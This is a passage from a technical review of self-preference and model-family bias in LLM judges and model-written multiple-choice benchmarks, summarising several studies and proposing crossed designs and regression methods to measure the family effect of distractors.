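Labels had a larger effect. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points regardless of the selection's actual source. Without a label, a model's characteristic choice of content was not enough to produce self-preference, which suggests that wording matters.

### When the judge's own answer is right

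Bias is hard to tell from good judgement when a task has no agreed correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used maths problems, MMLU questions and programming tasks, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on MMLU.

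A strong model can vote for itself in most of the pairs where its answer is wrong and still be correct in most of its votes for itself, because its answer is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is correct in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and it votes for itself in 930 of those. In the other 50 pairs its answer is wrong, and it votes for itself in 43, or 86%. Of its 973 votes for itself, 930 (95.6%) are correct.

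Even when a model votes for its own wrong answer 86% of the time, self-preference may not be the reason. A model that solved a problem incorrectly may be unable to tell which solution is right, and might have accepted the same mistake from any other model.

### Comparing wrong answers from different models

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. Suppose a Llama judge answered "Mercury" to the planet question and a reference model correctly answered "Venus". The control works as follows:

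1. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own, say 60%.
2. Find another model that also got the question wrong, such as a Gemma model that answered "Neptune".
3. Show the judge Gemma's answer against the same reference answer, and record the probability that it votes for Gemma's, say 55%.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the remaining 5 points count as self-preference.
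5. Average these differences over the questions the judge got wrong, and test whether the result is above zero.

When several other models got the question wrong, step 3 uses the average of the judge's votes for them. On tasks without a checkable answer, other models decide which answer is worse.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. It accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The size of the reduction varied considerably:

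| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 31.0% | +3.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

XSUM is one of the two data sets on which Panickssery and colleagues first reported self-preference. When an XSUM summary was worse than the reference, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for it if GPT-4 had written it than if another model had. But that result comes from only 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

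On MMLU, by contrast, seven of the eleven judges still significantly preferred their own answers. Among Qwen models, this preference grew with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. *Beyond the Surface*, which used reference ratings but not this control, found less bias in larger models. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, the judges compared models' written responses to MMLU questions, not the original answer options.

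The control can compare answers that are wrong to different degrees, although using only pairs with the same wrong answer gave similar results. It also matches answers only by whether they lost, regardless of which model wrote them. If the substitute answer comes from the judge's own family, the subtraction removes any preference for the family along with the effect of a hard question, so the remaining 10.4% could understate a judge's preference for its family's text.

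### The bias that remains

Self-preference persists even when requirements are clear. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tasks, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs failed, but 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5 makes few mistakes and the ones it makes are harder to spot. When the comparison included only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, the ratio fell to 5.5.

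Other results from the same study were much less extreme. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were close to 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, while the two Llama judges judged their own failures more harshly than those of unrelated models.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, out of a possible seven. Telling judges who wrote each answer reduced this by only 0.09, so hiding identities does little to prevent the bias. Judges are presumably responding to the answers themselves, possibly including their content. A judge that has learned a medical error may well repeat it in its own answer and then treat it as correct.

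In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to separate style from content. Five models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions about them and explained their choices. The same models then judged pairs of answers, one with the correct option and one with an incorrect option.

Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so the result is unlikely to be explained by the edits making the text worse.

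Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further. With little difference in style left, the judges favoured the answer they agreed with.

Style still affected the three stronger models' judgments when it conflicted with their own answers. They were more likely to accept the competitor's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three judges on this reading test, only Llama 4 Scout still preferred its own answers, by 6.5 points.

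### Relatives and students

Some judges also favour other models from their own family. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of the programming tests that gpt-oss-120B, a model from the same family, had failed. This was roughly 12 times its rate for unrelated models. The effect varies between families, even within one study. On Pombal and colleagues' medical conversations, Gemma judges were too lenient with other Gemma models, while Llama and Claude judges were slightly harder on other models from their own families than on unrelated models.

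Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They warn that this average includes authors' rankings of their own answers, so it does not show how much judges favor a relative's answers. But each family had two models, so combining this average with the 1.22 for authors gives separate estimates for the author and its relative. If both judges in a family count equally, the author ranked its answer about 1.4 positions higher than unrelated judges did, and its relative ranked it about 1.2 higher. Most of the bias would then extend to a relative's text.

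A model can also resemble another because of its training data. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model trained on text from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these "students".

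Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage across the two judges, each paired with its own student. The table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
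|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Training on another model's answers thus mattered far more than a shared family name. A model from any developer may therefore respond to GPT-4o's distractors as a model from GPT-4o's own family would, if it was trained on GPT-4o's answers. However, leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero.

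The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. A shared style can therefore influence a judge that cannot reliably identify the text's author. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, and these questions are the most similar to multiple-choice items.

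### From judging answers to choosing options

A judge has to pick the better text, whereas a test-taker has to pick the true option from a set written mostly to be false. A judge that favours text by a model from its own family helps that model, but a test-taker with the same preference lowers its own score if the text is a distractor.

Awuni and colleagues' coefficient of about 0.3 gives a rough idea of how large this penalty could be, because it is on the same scale as the pull of an option in the simple choice model. If each of the three distractors gains 0.3, the score in the earlier example drops from 47.5% to 40.2%. For a strong model that scores 94.8%, it drops to 93.1%. Most tests would probably show smaller drops, because the judges read full answers, while an option may be a single word with no style, such as "Mercury". The penalty would also shrink if the key were written in the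 same style as the distractors.

The scoring method can also favor same-family distractors. When an evaluator compares the probabilities of the options' full wording, a distractor that is more predictable to models in the generator's family has an advantage, even if those models show no other preference for it. But Awuni's models were writing answers meant to be good. A generator that has to write something false may produce text that is less predictable to models in its family.

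Recognition could instead raise the score, but only if the test-taker treated a familiar style as a sign that an option was made up. None of the judge experiments tests this. Judges often fail to recognise whole answers as their own, so a test-taker is unlikely to identify the author of a few words, though it could still respond to the style without knowing whose it is.

The effect of shared beliefs on judges carries over most directly to multiple-choice tests. When Mahbub and Feng made the answers alike in style, their judges chose the answer they agreed with, as a test-taker does anyway. But Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were often nearly as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer as for their own. Similarly, a test-taker's choice of a distractor from a model in its own family is evidence of a family effect only if it would have been less likely to choose an equally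 tempting one from an unrelated model.

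## What happens when a model writes the whole test

Some developers have a model write the whole test, including the stems, keys and distractors. Several studies have found that models tend to do better on tests they wrote themselves. Same-family distractors could explain this advantage, but so could the topic, the wording of the question and the answer that counts as correct, because the model chooses those too.

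### Measuring the advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write multiple-choice tests in mathematics and language understanding, then take them. The seven included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Plus. A high score on a self-written test may only mean that the test is easy, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written test:

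$$B = \frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{s_{\text{human}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{human}}}$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $\bar{s}$ is the reference models' average, and the subscripts show which test they took. $B$ is the model's self-bias. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test and 70% on the human one, and the reference models average 60% on both. The ratios are 1.33 and 1.17, so the self-bias is 0.17.

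The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, this is an advantage of about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding. A simpler method of writing tests also produced self-bias, with averages between 0.11 and 0.14 across three subjects.

The human test is an imperfect baseline, though. A model that saw it during training scores too high on it, which makes its self-bias look too small. In the example, a leak that raised the human-test score from 70% to 75% would halve the self-bias to 0.08. A statistical check found signs of such contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and four for language. Leaks also raise the reference average, which makes self-bias look too large for models that had not seen the test.

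The "human" test for language understanding was MMLU-Pro, which contains distractors written with the help of GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini therefore faced same-family distractors in the baseline too. The comparison overstates their self-bias if those distractors lowered their baseline scores, and understates it if the distractors raised them.

Difficulty alone can also change the ratio. In the simple choice model, if the key has a pull of 3 on the generator and 2 on the reference models, and every distractor has a pull of 0, the generator scores 87.0% and the reference models 71.1%, a ratio of 1.22. If every distractor's pull rises by 1 for all models, the scores fall to 71.1% and 47.5%, and the ratio rises to 1.50. A strong generator that happened to write a harder test would show a self-bias of nearly 0.3 even without any special affinity for its own questions. For a generator weaker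 than the reference models, a harder test would lower the ratio. The averages over seven generators are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

### Wrong keys, topics and style

Yuan and colleagues ran three more comparisons to find out where the advantage came from. In these, the model supplied only one component of the test.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
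|---|---|---|
| Keys for human-written questions | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
| New wording for human-written questions | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias on a fully self-written test | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Keys had by far the largest effect. The three parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, by a third in mathematics and about a fifth in language, so the percentages are shares of the sum, not of the self-bias. One possible reason for the excess is that a model makes more mistakes on hard questions from an existing test than on questions it wrote, which would inflate the figure for keys.

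The second row also needed outside annotators to reword and answer the questions. Human annotation was impractical at this scale, so Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini. The answer keys meant to be neutral for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini therefore came from another OpenAI model.

Most of the advantage appears when the generators supplied only the keys, and therefore without any same-family distractors. Any effect of the distractors' content should appear in the second row, since the generators presumably wrote the options along with the questions. That row amounts to about 1.5 points in mathematics and half a point in language when the reference models average 60%. It also includes the effect of topic, because a model may write questions about subjects it knows well. The distractors could still have a larger effect than this if they lowered the score while familiar topics raised it.

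### How a wrong key rewards a shared mistake

Suppose a Llama model writes the planet item and marks Mercury as the key. Venus, the correct answer, is now a false distractor. The test then gives credit to a related model that makes the same mistake but not to a model that chooses Venus.

If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, relatives of the generator choose the wrongly marked option at rate $a$, and equally able outsiders choose it at rate $b$, then

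$$\text{relatives' advantage} = w(a - b)$$

provided that both groups do equally well on the other items. With 5% wrong keys, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, relatives gain 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one point.

The tests in Yuan and colleagues' study had more wrong keys than that. o3-mini graded 87.7% of the keys in the mathematics tests as correct, with rates from 81.9% for tests written by Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for those written by QwQ-32B. With 12.3% wrong keys and the same values of $a$ and $b$, relatives would gain 2.5 points. More capable generators should make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the advantage in proportion.

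The values 0.6 and 0.4 are only illustrative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, error agreement is about 54% for related models and 40% for unrelated ones. With 12.3% of the keys wrong, those rates would give related models an advantage of 1.7 points if both groups got every wrongly keyed item wrong. The advantage would be smaller if some of the models knew the true answers.

The generator can gain much more than its relatives. If it repeats all its mistakes, $a$ is 1, and with $b = 0.4$ its advantage is 7.4 points, which is more than enough to explain the average self-bias in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' averages are for models taking their own tests, so they are a poor guide to how much a relative would gain.

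Their paper also contains a proof that models agree with their own keys more than with one another's. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If it also wrote the key by answering the question, the chance that its key and its later answer match is the sum of $p_i(y)^2$ over all answers. For $T$ models, the average chance of a match with one's own key exceeds the average with a key from a randomly drawn member of the group by

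$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{y}\left[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\right]^2$$

The formula's result is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities. Suppose one model answers "Venus" 70% of the time and "Mercury" 30%, while another does the reverse. Each matches its own key 58% of the time and the other's 42%. A model drawn at random from the two matches either key 50% of the time, so the formula gives 8 points.

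The proof concerns the average, so an individual model can still score higher on another model's keys than on its own. For example, a model that answers "Venus" 60% of the time and "Mercury" 40% of the time matches its own keys 52% of the time, but it would match 60% of the time if the keys came from a model that always answers "Venus".

### Comparing generators with one another

Researchers can avoid the problems of a human baseline by comparing a model's own test with tests from other models. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) did this with two GPT models, two Llama models and two Mixtral models. They calculated the difference between each model's score and the six-model average on each test. A model's bias factor is this difference on its own test minus its average difference on the other five. If a model is 10 percentage points above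 average on its own test and 6 points above average on the others, its bias factor is 0.04.

The bias factor, averaged over six data sets, was positive for four models and negative for both Llama models. The largest average was 0.061, for the smaller Mixtral model, and more than half of that came from one data set of tweets. Each test had only 200 examples, so some of the variation is probably noise.

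Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more biased towards their own data, but only the Mixtral pair in their results fits this conclusion. GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini. The paper reports an average bias factor of −0.095 for the larger Llama model, but this is the sum of its six values. Their mean is about −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama model's.

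The tasks were to identify what a user wants, find names in a text and rate how similar two sentences are. None used distractors, so the positive results must come from the texts or their labels.

### Questions with no true answer

Most tests have few wrong answer keys, but *Shared Imagination*, by Zhou and colleagues, tested models on invented concepts, so every key was arbitrary. This is like setting $w$ to 1 in the formula for wrong keys, which makes the advantage of related models $a - b$.

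The paper reports how often each model matched each writer's answer keys, but it does not average the results by family. On direct questions, which the writer composed without first writing a paragraph, the rates average 57% when a model answers its own questions, 55% when it answers those of another model in its family, and 53% when the writer is from a different family. These differences arise partly because some models answer better in general and some write easier questions. After an adjustment for both, models still match their own keys about four percentage points more often than models from other families do, but they match the keys of other models in their family only about one point more often. When the writer based the question on a paragraph it had composed, both advantages were below one point.

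The family advantage in the raw figures is small, and most of the agreement also occurs between models from different families. The rates also exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the direct questions.

Clues that any careful reader would spot explain only part of the agreement. Three AI researchers guessed the answers to 340 of the questions. They matched the key 35% of the time on direct questions and 55% of the time on questions based on a paragraph. The models averaged 86% on the paragraph-based questions. The researchers noticed some clues, mostly in how the stem related to the key. In a question about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", for example, only the key mentioned Flibulation.

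The 2025 journal version of the study adds a test in which models saw only the question and wrote their own answers. The results were similar. If models can match the writer's answer key without seeing any distractors, the distractors cannot be the main reason for their success.

The position of the correct answer can give a model an extra advantage on a test it wrote. Zhou and colleagues normally shuffled the options. When they kept the original order, match rates generally rose, and the largest increases, of as much as 10%, were for models answering their own direct questions. A model that tends to put the correct answer in a certain position may also tend to choose that position when answering. Test builders can remove this advantage by shuffling the options.

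### Tests without keys

The questions alone can also favour the model that wrote them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation, where there is no answer key and a judge scores the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, 200 per language, and each model translated all of them into English.

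The researchers separated the effect of the texts from that of the judge in three set-ups:

1. A model wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models, rated the translations.
2. The texts came from a human-written collection, and a model judged the translations.
3. The same model wrote the texts and judged the translations.

They ranked the three translators from 1 to 3 on each text and compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. A model that ranks 1.2 on its own test and 1.5 on the others has an advantage of 0.3 places. The paper reports such advantages as negative numbers, but in this table a positive number means the model ranked better on its own test.

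| Set-up | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own texts, independent scorer | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Human texts, own judge | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Own texts, own judge | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked somewhat higher on their own texts even when an independent program did the scoring, although a breakdown by language direction shows no statistically significant effect for Claude. Xu and colleagues argue that the biases from writing the texts and from judging compound, because models had a larger advantage when they did both than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT had a larger advantage when they only judged, using human-written texts, than when they did both. The texts were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the two biases simply add up.

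The advantage from the texts seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. It was at most 0.08 places when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Their texts in those two languages were much more repetitive, and 22.3% of Gemini's repeated the same phrases over and over. Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at translating its own broken texts cleanly.

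The writer's advantage was smaller when its texts were more varied. For Aymara and Bemba, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 texts most similar to the writer's other texts with the 50 least similar. Gemini's advantage was 0.24 places on the similar texts and 0.17 on the varied ones. GPT's fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and Claude's disappeared. This suggests that style would give the writer less of an advantage on an English exam, where models write fluently and with more variety. The small effect of wording in Yuan and colleagues' results is consistent with this.

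The texts also changed when a model had to write a reference translation alongside them. On Bemba texts, Gemini's average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues think models avoid writing what they cannot translate well. This would favour the writer only if the texts became easier for it than for other models. A generator that writes a stem and a key together may likewise avoid questions it cannot answer. It can't avoid them this way when people write the stem and key and it only adds distractors.

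Search engine tests are another case without answer options. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani and Ramineni (2025) found bias in test collections where language models wrote the queries, the labels marking which documents are relevant, or both.

### Why the results do not carry over to distractors

None of these studies changed only the source of the distractors while keeping the stems and keys fixed. Their results concern stems and keys at least as much as distractors, and several of the studies used no distractors. They are good evidence that a model should not be the only source of a test it will take, but they do not show that models reject same-family distractors more easily than others.

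Wrong keys can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose that on 5% of items, models from the generator's family answer "Mercury" 60% of the time and other models do so 40% of the time, and both groups otherwise answer "Venus". If the generator marked Mercury as the key, these items give its family a one-percentage-point advantage on the whole test. If someone corrects the key to Venus and leaves the options as they are, Mercury becomes a distractor and the family has a one-point disadvantage.

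## How to measure the family effect

Measuring the family effect requires an experiment that varies only the distractors. In a crossed design, several generators write distractors for the same questions, and every test-taker answers every version.

### Setting up the experiment

1. Choose stems and keys that people have written and checked, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Decide which models count as one family before seeing any results.
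3. Give one model from each family the same prompt for distractors, and have people write a set for the same stems.
4. Ask reviewers who don't know where the options came from to look for false distractors. If they find one in any version of an item, drop that stem from every version.
5. Put the key in the same position in every version of an item.
6. Test at least two models from each family, plus some from families that wrote nothing, and read all their answers in the same way.
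7. Compare how a change of distractors affects the generator's relatives with how it affects other models.

For the planet item, a Llama model might write the distractors Mercury, Mars and Neptune; a Qwen model might write Mercury, Jupiter and Saturn; and a teacher might write Mercury, Earth and Uranus. The question and the correct answer, Venus, stay the same.

The human version matters because its distractors don't come from any test-taker's own family. People should write new distractors for it, even if the stems come from an old test. Published options may be in a model's training data, and a model that remembers an item will do unusually well on the original version. The gap between its scores would then look like a penalty from its own family's distractors.

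Testing two models per family makes it possible to separate the generator from its relatives, which most studies of machine-written tests could not do.

The evaluation should control for the position of the key because of option-order bias. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models only the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges and moved the key through all four positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the key 12.2% of the time when it came first and 65.0% when it came last. Position should matter less when the model can read the question, but a similar bias could still be mistaken for a family effect if one generator's version had more keys in the last position than another's.

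### Why a model's score on its own items is not enough

Comparing a model's score on its own family's items with its score on other families' items mixes the family effect with differences in item difficulty.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eight models write computer science tests and twelve models answer them. The Claude model scored 79.0% on Claude's items and 88.1% on the others, a gap of −9.1 points. The gap was −3.1 for Qwen models and +2.6 for GPT models. They warn that a family may get a negative gap simply because it writes harder items.

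The difficulty figures allow a rough correction. The twelve models averaged 84.6% on Qwen's items and about 88.8% on the items from the other seven generators, so Qwen's were about 4 points harder. Correcting for this changes Qwen's gap from −3.1 to about +1. The same correction shrinks Claude's gap to about −6 and GPT's to about +1. Claude's figure comes from one model answering 243 of its own items, and that sample size alone gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Because the generators wrote whole items, some without answer options, none of these gaps is specific to distractors.

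Awuni and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for judges by comparing different judges' votes for the same family. This works because every judge casts the same number of votes. Test-takers' total scores aren't fixed, so a strong model can score higher on every version. Comparing models from the generator's family with other models on that generator's items therefore mixes the family effect with ability. To separate the two, a test must also compare each model's scores across versions written by different generators.

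### Taking the difference of two differences

The simplest model of the scores adds three parts:

$$\text{accuracy}_{tk} = a_t + d_k + g \cdot s_{tk}$$

Here $a_t$ is the ability of test-taker $t$, and $d_k$ is how much generator $k$'s distractors raise or lower every model's score. The term $s_{tk}$ is 1 if the test-taker and generator belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, so $g$ is the family effect.

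Suppose families A and B each write distractors for the same stems, and a model from each family takes both versions.

| Test-taker | A's distractors | B's distractors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 75% |

Write AB for the score of test-taker A on B's distractors, with the test-taker first. Switching from B's distractors to A's changes the two models' scores by

$$AA - AB = d_A - d_B + g$$

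$$BA - BB = d_A - d_B - g$$

Each model's ability has dropped out, because it is in both of that model's scores. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the difficulty of the distractors too:

$$(AA - AB) - (BA - BB) = 2g$$

With the numbers in the table, this is (70 − 80) − (75 − 75) = −10, so $g$ is −5 points. The shortcut would show a 10-point penalty for A and none for B. According to the model, both have a 5-point penalty, and A's distractors are 5 points harder for everyone. That extra difficulty doubles A's apparent penalty and cancels B's.

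The calculation assumes that the effect is the same size in both families. If it isn't, the result is the sum of the two effects, and a 10-point penalty for A with none for B would fit the table equally well. An outsider, O, can settle this. Since O is related to neither generator, OA − OB is purely the difference in difficulty, and

$$(AA - AB) - (OA - OB) = g_A$$

If the outsider scores 73% on A's distractors and 78% on B's, a difference of −5 points, then A's own effect is −10 − (−5) = −5 points. Human-written distractors can replace B's in this formula. This is safer if A might have learned from B's output, because A would then be related to both generators.

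When there are more families and each supplies one generator and one test-taker, the average effect is the mean of the same-family scores minus the mean of all the others. In the table, that is 72.5 − 77.5 = −5. Every test-taker and every generator appears exactly once among the same-family scores, so differences in ability and difficulty cancel.

### Why percentage points can mislead

Harder distractors take fewer points from a model that scores near 100% than from a weaker one, but the additive model assumes that every model loses the same number. The simple choice model from earlier shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the key has a pull of 1 on a weak model, A, and 4 on a strong one, B. Each of A's distractors has a pull of 0.5 on both models, each of B's has a pull of 0, and there is no family effect.

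| Test-taker | A's distractors | B's distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 35.5% | 47.5% | −12.0 |
| B (strong) | 91.7% | 94.8% | −3.1 |

The calculation gives (−12.0 + 3.1) / 2, or a penalty of about 4.5 points that doesn't exist.

Using log-odds solves this. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A's log-odds fall from −0.10 to −0.60 and B's from 2.90 to 2.40. Both fall by 0.5, so the difference between the two drops is correctly zero.

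In practice, an analyst would fit a logistic regression to every individual answer:

$$\ln\frac{P_{tik}}{1 - P_{tik}} = a_t + b_{ik} + \gamma \, s_{tk}$$

$P_{tik}$ is the probability that test-taker $t$ answers stem $i$ correctly with generator $k$'s distractors. The item effect $b_{ik}$ is the easiness of that stem with those distractors, so relatives and outsiders are always compared on identical items. The family effect is now $\gamma$, and a negative value is still a penalty. If $\gamma$ is −0.3, a model that would have scored 70% scores about 63%, and one that would have scored 95% scores about 93%.

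The regression can also separate different kinds of relationship, with one term for the model's own distractors and another for a sibling's, or separate terms for a shared developer and a shared base model. Because the same model answers each stem several times, the analysis should also account for how well that model knows the fact being tested. Otherwise it will treat those answers as independent and understate the error in its estimates.

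A single ability score may be too crude. If Qwen models are unusually good at mathematics and a Qwen generator's distractors are hardest on the mathematics questions, the regression could fail to separate mathematical skill from the family effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied family differences on individual items of five existing benchmarks. They allowed for many kinds of ability, then estimated how far each family's results on each item differed from what those abilities predicted.

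They next rescored the models using the half of the items with the smallest family differences. On four of the five benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other. Random item sets of the same length and similar difficulty typically reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

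Families therefore differ on particular items for many reasons, and Zheng and Yang caution that such a difference doesn't prove an item unfair or show what caused it. The same problem arises when Llama models do badly on items with Llama-written distractors in a finished benchmark, because those questions might just cover subjects that Llama models know less well. A crossed design makes it possible to check this by also pairing the same questions with other distractors.

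### Items that mix several sources

Instead of making separate versions, a test builder can put distractors from several sources into one item. Each wrong answer then reveals which source the test-taker found more tempting. In the choice model, the pull of distractor $j$ on test-taker $t$ becomes

$$u_{tj} = v_j + h \, s_{tj}$$

where $v_j$ is the option's pull on every model, $s_{tj}$ is 1 if a relative of the test-taker wrote it, and $h$ is the extra pull on relatives. A positive $h$ makes distractors more tempting to relatives, so it lowers their scores.

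When all the items have the same mix of sources, the error counts give a quick estimate. Let $M$ be the average share of errors that falls on each model-written option and $H$ the share that falls on the human-written one. Then

$$h = \ln\left(\frac{M}{H}\right)_{\text{relatives}} - \ln\left(\frac{M}{H}\right)_{\text{outsiders}}$$

For Huynh and colleagues' video test, which mixed Qwen and human distractors, this formula gives the value of 0.11 mentioned earlier.

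The published percentages imply that Qwen models made very roughly 3,200 of the 7,645 errors. If all the errors were independent, the standard error of $h$ would be about 0.06, and the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.22. The models got about 49% of these questions right. At that accuracy, an $h$ of 0.11 would lower Qwen models' scores by about 2 points, and an $h$ of 0.22 would lower them by about 4. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since all 17 models answered the same 896 questions. The results are therefore compatible with either a small penalty or no effect.

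Mixed items need fewer answers than separate versions because each test-taker chooses directly between the sources. But their results may not predict what happens when one model writes all the distractors. A human-written option between two Qwen ones may stand out by its style, which can't happen when Qwen writes all three. An analysis of errors alone also leaves out correct answers, so it can't detect a change that makes all the wrong options more tempting by the same amount.

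### A real case: PolicyBench

PolicyBench is a test of how well models understand Chinese and American public policy. In an appendix, *PolicyLLM*, the paper that introduced it, describes an experiment close to a crossed design. GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Qwen-3 each wrote a set of questions, and seven models answered all three sets as well as a baseline set to which all three generators contributed. These are the scores:

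| Test-taker | Claude's questions | GPT's questions | Qwen's questions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 69% | 49% | 89% | 84% |
| Claude-4-Haiku | 47% | 81% | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 82% | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 74% | 85% | 66% |
| Qwen-3 | 86% | 88% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 81% | 85% | 90% | 83% |
| Llama-4 | 84% | 88% | 89% | 82% |

*PolicyLLM* compares each generator's score on its own questions with its score on the baseline. GPT-4o scores 7 points higher on its own questions, Qwen-3 scores 3 points higher, and Claude-4-Sonnet scores 15 points lower. The paper attributes GPT-4o's gain to the model exploiting its own style and Claude-4-Sonnet's drop to "self-strictness".

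But these figures don't account for differences in question difficulty. Llama-4, which isn't related to any of the generators, also scored 6 points higher on GPT's questions than on the baseline. Easier questions could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-4o's 7-point gain. The baseline is also a poor reference because it includes some of each generator's questions.

A better estimate uses Llama-4 as the outsider and the other two generators' questions as the comparison. GPT-4o scored 82% on its own questions and averaged 78% on Claude's and Qwen's, a gain of 4 points. Llama-4 scored 88% on GPT-4o's questions and averaged 86.5% on the other two sets, a gain of 1.5 points. The estimate for GPT-4o is the difference between these gains, +2.5 points. The same calculation gives +2 for Qwen-3 and +4.5 for Claude-4-Sonnet, so Claude's large penalty becomes an advantage.

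The new figure for Claude is no more trustworthy than the old one, as using a single generator for comparison makes clear:

| Model | Published figure | Compared with both other generators | Compared with each one separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7 | +2.5 | +7 (Claude), −2 (Qwen) |
| Qwen-3 | +3 | +2 | +1 (Claude), +3 (GPT) |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | −15 | +4.5 | +24 (GPT), −15 (Qwen) |

Claude's effect is (69 − 49) − (84 − 88) = +24 when GPT's questions are the comparison, and (69 − 89) − (84 − 89) = −15 when Qwen's are. The additive model can't be right for Claude, because it predicts the same effect with either comparison. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Claude has an advantage or a penalty.

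For the generators' siblings, the same calculation with both other generators gives +0.5 for GPT-4o-mini, +4 for Qwen-2.5 and −32 for Claude-4-Haiku. The results for the two Claude models have opposite signs, so the siblings don't help measure the family effect.

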